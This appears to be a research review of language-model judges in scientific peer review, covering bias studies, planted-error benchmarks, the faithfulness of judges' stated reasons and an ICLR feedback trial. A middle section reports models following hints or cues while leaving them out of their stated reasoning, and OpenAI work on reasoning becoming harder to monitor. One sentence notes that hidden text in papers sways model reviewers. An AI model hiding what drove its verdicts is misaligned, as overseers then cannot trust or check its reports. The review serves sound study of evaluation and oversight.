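The effect of confidence is probably real, but it may not be purely a bias about style. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions (such as "appears" or "tends to") per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones had 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal academic writing. Hedging can also change what a sentence means. In a published example, a method that works "while preserving" the content of a paper becomes, in the cautious version, one that works "while seeking to preserve" it. The second method may fail to preserve the content, so a careful reviewer could reasonably give it less credit. An automatic check of factual consistency also gave the cautious versions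 the lowest score, 0.895, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones.

The wording of a review matters too, as *Judging a Review by its Cover* found for most model-based measures of review quality.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested whether author names and institutions affect a model's reviews. The audit, published in August 2026, used two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, and 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each model reviewed every paper without author details, with authors from prestigious universities, and with authors from invented institutions that sounded small. The average scores hardly differed:

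| Model | Authors hidden | Prestigious institutions | Invented small institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Author identity also made no significant difference to how many planted errors the models found. Alharbi concludes that there is no evidence of affiliation bias, but the scores are a weak test of this. The models gave papers about a 7 on average whatever their quality, so they could not have favoured famous authors by much. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to borderline ones and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. When the models saw only the text, their averages for all three groups were between 7.0 and 7.2.

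Other models may behave differently. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier work that did find bias related to authors' affiliation, seniority and publication history. Removing names may not be enough to prevent it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* reports that recent models can identify who wrote some papers from the title alone. The conference had already decided on those papers, so the result matters most when authors resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere.

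Text hidden in a paper can also sway model reviewers, as Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, confirmed.

### Useless length and human evaluators

People also respond to irrelevant features when they judge reviews. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) asked NeurIPS 2022 participants to rate the quality of reviews from 1 to 7. The paper reports the randomised trial on review length that Ebrahimi and colleagues cite in *RottenReviews*.

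For the trial, the researchers chose ten reviews and padded them without adding information, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They then randomly gave each of 458 experienced reviewers and meta-reviewers either the original or the padded version of one review. None of them had handled the paper that their review was about.

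The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. If one rating of each version of the same review were picked at random, the padded version would be rated higher 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Padding most increased ratings of whether the review "covers all the required aspects", by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It also raised ratings of how well the review supported its criticisms by 0.31 points, although it added no new support. Padding raised the overall rating by 0.39 points among meta-reviewers and 0.58 among reviewers, but there were only 124 meta-reviewers, so this difference could be chance.

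Goldberg and colleagues also used a much larger set of 24,638 ratings to measure how often people disagree. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither gave them equal scores, they ranked them in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings. So people agreed on roughly 70% of pairs, about the same as the 69% on which GPT-4o agreed with the students in *RottenReviews*. The reviews and raters were different, so this doesn't establish that GPT-4o was as good as a person, but we can't expect a model to agree with people much more than they agree with each other.

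Authors were also biased towards reviews that recommended accepting their paper, rating them 1.41 points higher on average than reviews that recommended rejecting it. The researchers compared 418 pairs of reviews, one favourable and one unfavourable, with both reviews in a pair rated by the same author. The two reviews in each pair were of similar length, and other people had rated them about equally. This supports Du and colleagues' decision not to let authors determine which criticisms are deficient.

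### Altering papers, reviews and author responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, tested GPT-4o as a meta-reviewer. They took 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, with their reviews and author responses, and had GPT-4o alter either the paper, the reviews or the responses. GPT-4o then read all three and gave the paper a score from 1 to 10 and a decision.

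Li and colleagues used one prompt for an overall score only, one for separate scores for qualities such as soundness and presentation, and one for brief justifications in the style of an ICLR meta-review. The table shows how much each alteration changed the average overall score. The researchers expected damage to papers or author responses to lower the score. Altered reviews should have left it unchanged, since a good meta-reviewer would recognise a bad review and discount it.

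| Alteration | Expected change | Score only | Separate scores | Brief justifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper exaggerates its contribution | Lower | +0.34 | +0.08 | +0.47 |
| Paper omits details of its methods | Lower | +0.36 | +0.09 | +0.48 |
| Paper has typos and disorganised text | Lower | +0.32 | +0.06 | +0.47 |
| Review is hostile | None | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| Review contains false criticisms | None | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.42 |
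| Review recommends a strong reject | None | −1.65 | −0.01 | −0.58 |
| Response is hostile | Lower | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Response leaves out major replies | Lower | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| Response is badly presented | Lower | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.16 |

None of the six alterations that should have lowered the score did so. Some of the expectations are debatable, since a rude response is arguably irrelevant to the paper's quality. But omitting details of the methods clearly makes a paper worse, and that alteration raised the score.

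Exaggeration, omissions and typos are very different faults, yet with each prompt they raised the score by almost the same amount, so the rise doesn't mean that GPT-4o rewards missing methods. The likely cause is something that the three altered versions have in common. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o prefers text it wrote itself. But when GPT-4o reviewed the altered papers without seeing any reviews or responses, its overall scores fell slightly, by 0.04 to 0.07 points, which doesn't fit that explanation. The researchers could have tested it by having GPT-4o rewrite the papers without damaging them, but they report no such control, so the table can't show how much the damage itself mattered. It does show that GPT-4o, as meta-reviewer, hardly distinguished between missing methods and typos.

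The false criticisms come closest to testing whether a model can judge review statements, but the score is a poor measure of that. Li and colleagues think the model may have mistaken false criticisms for thoroughness. It might instead have recognised them as false and discounted the whole review, including its valid criticisms, which would also raise the score. The researchers would need to ask the model which criticisms are false to tell these explanations apart.

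The reviewer's recommendation had by far the largest effect. When GPT-4o gave only an overall score, changing a positive recommendation to a strong reject lowered that score by 1.65 points. For comparison, if one of four reviewers lowers a score from 7 to 1, the average falls by 1.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the model relied heavily on the numerical ratings and often neglected the content of the reviews. A meta-reviewer has some reason to consider a rating, but not to let it replace the review's content.

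Asking for more reasoning had mixed effects. When the prompt asked for brief justifications, the drop shrank to 0.58 points, but the false criticisms and the damage to papers raised scores more than before. When it asked for separate scores, the drop almost disappeared, but no other alteration changed the score by more than 0.09 points either, so this prompt may have made the score less responsive to everything. The strong reject still led to significantly more rejections with all three prompts. Results with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were mostly similar.

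Alharbi also had a model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, act as editor and decide whether to accept each paper after reading it and two model-written reviews. It agreed with the conference's decision in 60.6% of cases, exactly as often as a rule that accepts any paper with an average score of at least 6. The reviewing models gave average scores of 7 or more to every group of papers, so the rule accepts nearly everything. The editor may have done the same, so the equal agreement rates aren't clear evidence that it, too, relied on ratings.

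Models may also miss defects in a paper's reasoning. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) edited good papers so that the research logic no longer held. The automatic reviews should have become more critical on average, but the reviewing systems failed to detect the flaws.

### Planted errors

Other studies plant specific errors in papers and check whether a model's review mentions them, because a change in score doesn't show whether the model noticed a particular error. This tests whether a model can find flaws, not whether it can judge review statements, but it doesn't need human reviews as the answer key. The results are still relevant to judging, because a model that can't recognise an error in a paper may reject a reviewer's correct complaint about it. Judging is easier, though, since the reviewer has already said what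 to look for.

Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers and checked that each could be detected. For example, one abstract claimed a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results still showed 2.25. With an ordinary reviewing prompt, the two models found 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to cross-check claims against the results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. Alharbi doesn't report how many false alarms the instruction added, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better checking rather than from flagging more problems overall.

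Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictions between numbers when it saw only the text, and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Neither model noticed when a paper reversed the direction of a trend. Adding the paper's figures lowered detection and raised the scores. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

Newer models do much better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues describe a benchmark of 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each preprint. All but one of the copies contained one error in a citation, one in the numbers, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a conflict between methods and results. The errors ranged from subtle, like a changed sign in a minor term, to blatant, like percentages that add up to more than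 100. Three models voted on whether a review had identified each error.

The researchers tested twelve systems. Six were single models given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a detailed 978-line prompt. Two were Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and open files, with each of the same prompts. Another was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software that checks calculations and retrieves cited papers. The other three were already publicly available. The table shows the share of planted errors that each system found.

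| System | Prompt | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
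| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Its own | 40.7% | Not run |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | Its own | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Its own | 1.1% | 1.7% |

With the same one-sentence prompt, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 50 percentage points in both fields. A result for one leading model is therefore a poor guide to another, even one released at about the same time. The detailed prompt narrowed the gap to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning, mostly by helping the weaker models. Some of the original gap must therefore reflect what the models checked by default rather than what they were able to check.

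Claude Code's results support this. It had the same model and tools with both prompts, but with the short one it read the paper and replied without running any calculations. With the detailed prompt, it wrote scripts to check the numbers and found more than twice as many errors. Even then, it never retrieved a cited paper in the astrophysics test, although it could have. It found 27% of the citation errors in that test, while Skepthical, which has to retrieve cited papers, found 47%.

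Skepthical had the highest total in astrophysics, but this lead also depends on the prompt. With a shorter version of the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 alone found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, almost the same as Skepthical.

### False alarms on clean copies

The systems also reviewed an unaltered copy of each paper, so the researchers could look for false alarms. In astrophysics, every system except the two small open-weight ones, PaperAudit-Bench and OpenReviewer-8B, had a rate of clearly false problems below 9% of those it raised. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of the other nine systems that ran and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the remaining three, which were the single models with detailed prompts.

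These false-positive rates are shares of all the flags a system raises, so they depend on the number of correct flags as well as false ones. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms on the machine-learning papers, 9 instead of 12, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%. A system with a low rate can also miss most errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the short prompt had the lowest rate in machine learning, 3.5%, but found only 11.1% of the planted errors.

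Differences between the studies help explain why these rates were below 10% when five out of six flags in ReviewCritique were wrong. A real paper has many weaknesses even without planted errors, and a flag that identifies one counts as correct. The sound sentences in ReviewCritique offered far more opportunities for false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues also counted only clear claims that a problem exists, and kept ambiguous cases separate from false ones.

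The false-flag rates may also be too low, because language models decided whether most of the general criticisms and citation complaints were justified. Only 3% of the flags about general issues were judged false. The panel of three models included GPT-5.4, which approved two thirds of the model-written criticisms that experts had rejected in the Nature-family study. The researchers checked mathematical flags with computer algebra and found that 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Models may be worse at mathematics than at general criticism, but the stricter check could also explain part of the difference.

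### How planted errors differ from natural ones

The main advantage of a planted error is that its label is nearly certain. The researcher knows what changed and where, and doesn't have to rely on experts who may disagree or authors who may concede too much. This certainty doesn't extend to the rest of the paper, which may contain real errors, so the false alarms needed a panel of judges.

The same procedure can make planted errors artificially easy to find. A researcher who changes one passage usually leaves the rest of the paper as it was, so the error contradicts something nearby. A model can find the inflated speed-up by comparing two numbers. Real errors often run through a whole paper. If the X-ray program had accidentally been tested on images it was trained on, the abstract, tables and conclusion would all report the same inflated accuracy, so a reader would have to notice the flaw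 in the method. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore exclude problems such as missing controls and inadequate experiments from what their benchmark measures.

Teo and colleagues compared planted and natural errors more directly in October 2026. Their benchmark has 1,164 contradictions, which GPT-4.1 inserted into different copies of 257 conference papers. Their own reviewing system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found 28% of the contradictions with one review and 41% when a mention in any of four reviews counted. Three older systems found 6% or 7%.

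The researchers then ran these systems on 211 papers that the authors had withdrawn because of an error. Their own system identified the same error as the authors in 16% of cases and a similar problem in 26%. The gap between planted and real errors is larger than the overall figures suggest, because errors that lead to withdrawal are usually serious, whereas many of the planted contradictions concern small details. The system found 61% of the planted contradictions of a paper's main claims with a single review.

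Planted errors are artificial, but that explains only part of this gap. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning conferences. Some authors also described their error so vaguely that it was hard to tell whether the review had found it.

But human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions didn't flow naturally from the surrounding text. In one example, the authors had described their method as simple and novel and said it needed no training. The altered version says that the method requires extensive training and offers nothing new, which few authors would write about their own work.

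## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its label

Researchers can also test a judge's explanations by altering its inputs. If one change to the prompt reverses a label, they know the change influenced the judge and can check whether the stated reason mentions it.

A reason can be good in three ways. It is correct if it is true and justifies the label. It matches the expert's reason if both describe the same fault. It is faithful if it reflects what led the model to choose the label.

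Suppose a judge flags the sentence "The authors trained the program only once" and explains that nobody needs to train such a program twice. The label is right because the X-ray paper reports five runs, but the judge's reason is wrong. A meta-reviewer who forwarded that reason would give the reviewer a bad argument.

Another reviewer correctly objects that the X-rays come from only two hospitals, and the model accepts this comment. A researcher then adds a note that another judge marked the comment as deficient. The model now flags it and gives the reason that "the reviewer does not explain how hospitals differ". This is true, and an expert might have made the same point, but the model changed its label because of the note and wrote a plausible reason to fit the new label.

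The word overlap that Du and colleagues measured shows only how closely a model's reasons match those of experts. A model can give the same reason as an expert and still reach a different judgement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a law exam answer that omitted the decisive section of the statute. A human examiner gave it 1.0 because of the omission, while Claude 4.6 Opus noted the same omission but gave it 5.5.

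### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with a reason that names the real problem. Seven models chose the better of two answers to questions in fields such as medicine and law. GPT-4o had planted an error in one answer of each pair, so the researchers knew which error a good reason should name.

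On 245 hard pairs, the share of correct verdicts with a good reason ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are too imprecise to rank the models, because the published percentages and intervals are consistent with samples of only about 4 to 13 reasons per model. Across the models, roughly two thirds of those reasons were good, so counting only correct verdicts would have considerably overstated how well the judges performed.

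### Testing faithfulness with a cue

An explanation alone doesn't show what caused a label, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They add a cue that shouldn't matter, such as another judge's verdict, and find the cases where the label changes in the direction of the cue. Then they count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

In an example with invented numbers, a judge labels 300 review comments as sound. A researcher runs the judge again with the note "Another judge marked this comment as deficient" above each comment. The judge now labels 60 of them as deficient, and nine of the 60 explanations mention the other judge, so the disclosure rate is 15%.

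Some of those labels would have changed anyway on a second run. Suppose the researcher reruns the original prompt without the note, and the judge flags 15 of the 300 comments. The note then probably caused only about 45 of the 60 changes, and the disclosure rate is closer to 9/45, or 20%. The researcher can't tell which 45 changes the note caused. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases a filtering method that makes such estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

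The test also doesn't cover comments the judge would have flagged without the note, and a model can mention a cue without relying on it. Some cues are reasonable evidence, so a careful meta-reviewer might give another judge's verdict some weight, but should then say so.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Most experiments that put a cue in the prompt test question answering rather than judging. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues studied chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They found that models often followed a cue without mentioning it in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to newer models that reason at length. These models also seldom mentioned a hint, even when it had clearly changed their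 answer.

In these studies, the hint points to one of the options. It may be a remark such as "I think the answer is A", a mark next to an option, an answer in the question's metadata, or solved examples in which the same option is always the answer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the result with three small models and hints that pointed to a randomly chosen option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time, for every model, dataset and type of hint. Hints in metadata or visual marks almost never appeared in the reasoning.

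Disclosure also depends on which text the reader sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both its reasoning and its final answer in 32.3%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in its final answer in 0.5%. Someone who read only the final answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who read the reasoning. A meta-reviewer who receives a label and a short explanation likewise sees only the final answer.

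### Cues given to judges

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the test on six models acting as judges. Each model chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers gave one text an invented date of 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the dates. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories.

The table shows five of the judges. "Shift" is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text when the dates were swapped. "Mentions" is the percentage of reasons that referred to the date.

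| Judge | Answers: shift | Answers: mentions | Stories: shift | Stories: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date. All six judges preferred the newer text.

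The zeros are the clearest result. The rates for Gemma and Qwen are harder to interpret because they cover all reasons, not just those for changed verdicts, so Qwen's 57% isn't a disclosure rate. Mentioning the date also didn't stop it from influencing the verdict. A preference for recent information could be defensible for factual answers, but hardly for stories. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with similar cues, found that judges explained their verdicts by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead of the cues. Those reasons suit almost any text, so a reader would have no cause to doubt them.

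These judges are old, but newer ones also follow misleading information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. For 24 outdated citations, the researchers had deleted the replacement from that record, so it listed the old standard as still in force. They counted a flag only if the judge's stated reason was that a newer standard had replaced the cited one.

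| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In most of the missed cases, the judges reported no problem. The reply format had no option for reporting that the record conflicted with the documents, so the researchers added one. Gemini then reported a conflict in 14 of the 24 cases, while the other three judges rarely or never did. Gemini had evidently detected many of the conflicts, but a reply in the original format would not have shown this.

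A judge used by a meta-reviewer may receive similar signals from authors' responses, reviewers' scores or an earlier judge. Shah and colleagues cite work by Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) in which judges moved towards earlier scores even when told to disregard them. They also cite a study in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so the effect isn't universal. None of these experiments used review comments, and no one has measured how often judges of reviews disclose such influences.

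### Unfaithful or merely incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava object that a reason can leave out a cue and be incomplete without being unfaithful. In the example of the two hospitals, the note might have made the model look harder for a fault. If the model then found that the reviewer had explained too little, and flagged the comment because of that, the stated reason did contribute to the label, although the note did too.

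Researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots to test whether it had affected the answer. Among cases that the cue test had classified as unfaithful, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and up to 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had affected it without mentioning the hint.

They also let the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it reached almost 90% for one model, but it stayed below 50% for the other two. For metadata and visual marks, more attempts made little difference. The 90% sounds reassuring, but if every attempt had the same chance $p$ of mentioning the hint, a value of about 13% would be enough:

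$$1-(1-p)^{16} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.13$$

The objection is correct about what "unfaithful" means, but it does little to help a meta-reviewer, who reads one explanation and needs to know about the note regardless of whether omitting it makes the reason unfaithful or incomplete.

### Written reasoning in newer models

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how training affects monitorability, which is how well an observer can use a model's reasoning to identify particular aspects of its actions, such as whether the model will cause harm. The researchers measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what the reasoning contains.

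Models that had improved at predicting text, and some with changed architectures, reasoned better without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor in this way, although they call both measures imperfect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

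These results don't come from judging tasks, and a model that can decide without written reasoning may still use it. In tests by Song and colleagues, GPT-5.5 needed written reasoning to judge review comments one at a time, but not to judge all the comments in a review together. If it had explained the labels it gave without written reasoning, the explanation would not have been a record of how it reached them.

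The trend may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. That result does not establish whether the training would make a judge disclose a cue.

### Giving the reason before the label

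Models write their text in order, so a reason that follows the label can't have influenced it. A reason that comes first could have influenced the label, but the model may already have been likely to give that label and written the reason to fit.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning first makes judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. But consistent verdicts don't show that the stated reasons produced them, and reasoning doesn't correct every mistake. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which tested how models evaluate sources, found that four models responded to language that sounded methodical but hardly distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. This happened with and without written reasoning, and the researchers conclude that the weakness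 was present before the reasoning began. A judge with the same weakness could accept a criticism because it sounds technical and then explain at length why it was convincing.

### Requiring a quotation from the paper

A program can catch invented evidence by checking whether a quotation occurs in the paper. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that models tended to cite irrelevant or non-existent legal provisions, and that restricting them to provisions and facts already extracted from the documents reduced this risk.

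A person still has to decide whether the quotation supports the label. For example, a reviewer might write that the authors trained the program only once, and the judge might label this false, quoting "we trained the program five times" from the paper. If, according to an appendix, this applies only to a smaller version of the program, the quotation is accurate but misleading.

A genuine quotation may support a label without having caused it. For example, a judge might accept the reviewer's claim about a single training run, flag it after seeing another judge's verdict, and then find the sentence about five runs. The label would be right and the evidence good, but the judge would have missed the error without the other judge's verdict. TADDLE must collect evidence from its tools before it decides, but that evidence may not have caused its label either. To test whether a label depended on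 a quoted passage, a researcher could delete the passage and run the judge again. If the label stayed the same and nothing else in the paper made the same point, the label probably did not depend on the passage.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a stricter procedure with five small open-weight models that compared pairs of summaries. The model first wrote notes with quotations, which it could not change later, and then scored the summaries using only those notes. The researchers compared this with a simple prompt for a verdict and a short explanation, and with one that listed criteria to consider before deciding. In one experiment, they attached false labels for the type of system that had written each summary, and later revealed the true ones. The models then changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the simple prompt and 76% to 82% with the criteria, but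 only 5% to 22% with the fixed notes.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Most of the experiments used two paraphrases of the same summary, for which the right verdict was a tie. Models with fixed notes called 82% to 94% of these pairs a tie when they saw no labels. A judge that always answered "tie" would have scored perfectly, so these tests can't show whether fixed notes help when one text really is better. The comparison with the criteria prompt is also a doubtful test of order, because that prompt's published template puts the verdict before the explanation. Tapwal and colleagues describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

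### Having a second model check the reason

A second model can check whether a reason is true, supports the label or mentions a known cue. This works well when the model has something definite to look for. In the test with planted errors, Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether each reason named the relevant problem. It agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of 120 reasons, and in all ten disagreements it rejected a reason that the annotator had accepted. However, the annotator had seen the model's labels, which may have raised the agreement.

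Without a planted error, the task is closer to judging the review comment again. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared models with a legal expert who assessed whether passages from court cases explained the cases' outcomes. Agreement was at best fair, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for reliable estimates. The models also often disagreed with one another about the same document.

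A second model doesn't verify that an explanation is faithful, because it gets the same explanation as any other reader. If the first judge followed a note and wrote a sound reason afterwards, the second model should approve that reason. Only comparing the labels given with and without the note would reveal its influence.

### When a checkable reason is enough

For a factual error, it largely doesn't matter whether the stated reason is what led the model to flag the comment, as long as an editor can check that reason independently. If the judge quotes the paper's sentence about five training runs, the editor can read it in context and see that the reviewer was wrong.

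A model's stated reason is useful when it points to specific evidence, the evidence settles the question, and the editor checks it. A complaint that a reviewer "does not explain enough" doesn't settle the question, because it could apply to most comments, including many that the model let pass.

Checkable reasons also can't show whether a judge treats reviewers equally. Suppose ten reviewers each call a paper "not novel" without naming any earlier work, and the judge flags only the comments from the five who recommended rejection. The judge's reason for each flag would be correct and easy to check, but the judge would still be biased. To detect the bias, the editor would have to look at the unflagged comments, for which many judges give no reasons, or change the recommendations and run the judge again. Faithfulness therefore matters more when a conference decides whether to trust a judge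 across thousands of reviews than when an editor handles a single flag.

Editors can also check a model's reasons badly. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read models' reasoning about moral questions, and some of that reasoning contained errors. They were worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented claims, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error. An editor who already doubts a reviewer may likewise accept a quotation without looking for the appendix that qualifies it.

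## The ICLR 2025 trial: automated feedback to reviewers

A judge's flags can go privately to the reviewer who wrote the comments instead of to an editor. The reviewer knows what each comment meant and can correct it before the authors see it. ICLR tried this in October and November 2024, during reviewing for its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system of language models sent suggestions on almost 19,000 reviews and how the reviewers responded.

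### How the system drafted and filtered suggestions

The system, called Review Feedback Agent, looked for three problems:

- Vague or unjustified comments. If a reviewer wrote that the X-ray paper "overlooks important earlier work", the system would ask which work.
- Possible misreadings. If a reviewer asked how often the authors had trained the program, the system would quote the sentence about five runs and ask whether it answered the question.
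- Unprofessional remarks, such as personal attacks on the authors.

It ignored summaries and praise, so it could not catch the undeserved praise that models also missed in ReviewCritique.

Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the feedback. Two, with the same instructions, read the paper and the review and independently drafted suggestions. A third merged the two lists. A fourth, the critic, checked every quotation and factual claim against the paper and removed trivial suggestions. The fifth put the result into a standard format. Because all five were the same model, the critic may have made the same mistakes as the drafting models, much as GPT-4 repeated its mistakes across Du and colleagues' two prompts.

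Language models then ran four reliability tests on the finished suggestions:

1. The suggestion must do more than praise the comment.
2. It must address the reviewer, not the authors of the paper.
3. It must add something to what the reviewer already wrote.
4. It must have the right format.

If the suggestions failed any test, the system started over. After a second failure it sent nothing, which happened for 829 reviews.

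Thakkar and colleagues write that these tests reduced the risk of hallucination (invented content). But none of the four checks whether a suggestion is true or whether the comment needed one. Suppose a reviewer received feedback that the X-ray paper already contained a comparison with radiologists when it didn't. The suggestion would be constructive, addressed to the right person, new and well formatted, so it would pass all four tests, and only the critic could have stopped it.

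The developers had chosen 50 older reviews that they considered poor and refined their prompts until the system gave good feedback on all of them. This set therefore could not show how the system would treat good reviews.

### Randomisation and results

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. The system was set to comment on every review of the papers in the first group, half of each paper's reviews in the second and none in the third. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for feedback and left the other 22,364 as controls. Suggestions arrived about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and only that reviewer and the program chairs could see them. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

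Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback, with an average of 3.7 suggestions each. The system found nothing to improve in 2,692, and the other 829 failed the reliability tests. Together, these reviews without feedback made up 15.7% of the selected reviews. Thakkar and colleagues report this share as fewer than 8%, but that is the percentage of all reviews in the trial.

| Outcome | Feedback | Control |
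|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised | 26.6% | 9.4% |
| Average change in review length | +21 words | +7 words |
| Average length of authors' responses | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of reviewers' replies | 116 words | 110 words |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The first row counts only the reviews that received feedback, while the control group also includes reviews where the system would have found nothing to improve. A fairer comparison uses all 22,467 selected reviews. At least 22.4% of those were revised, so the gap is at least 13 percentage points instead of 17. That is still a large effect, and the randomisation leaves little doubt that the feedback caused it. Some of the 5,031 reviewers who revised after feedback would have done so anyway, about 1,800 of them if everyone who received feedback would otherwise have revised at the control group's rate.

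Thakkar and colleagues emphasise that reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. But reviewers in the control group who revised also added words, roughly 55 to 75 judging from the published averages. The feedback therefore seems to have worked mainly by getting more reviewers to revise, and much less by making each revision longer.

Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or 17.5%. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which had written the suggestions, also judged whether each one was adopted, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of 222 suggestions. The count doesn't distinguish changes that the feedback caused from changes that reviewers would have made anyway. To estimate how many they would have made anyway, the researchers could have generated suggestions for control reviews, withheld them from the reviewers and counted how many matched the reviewers' edits.

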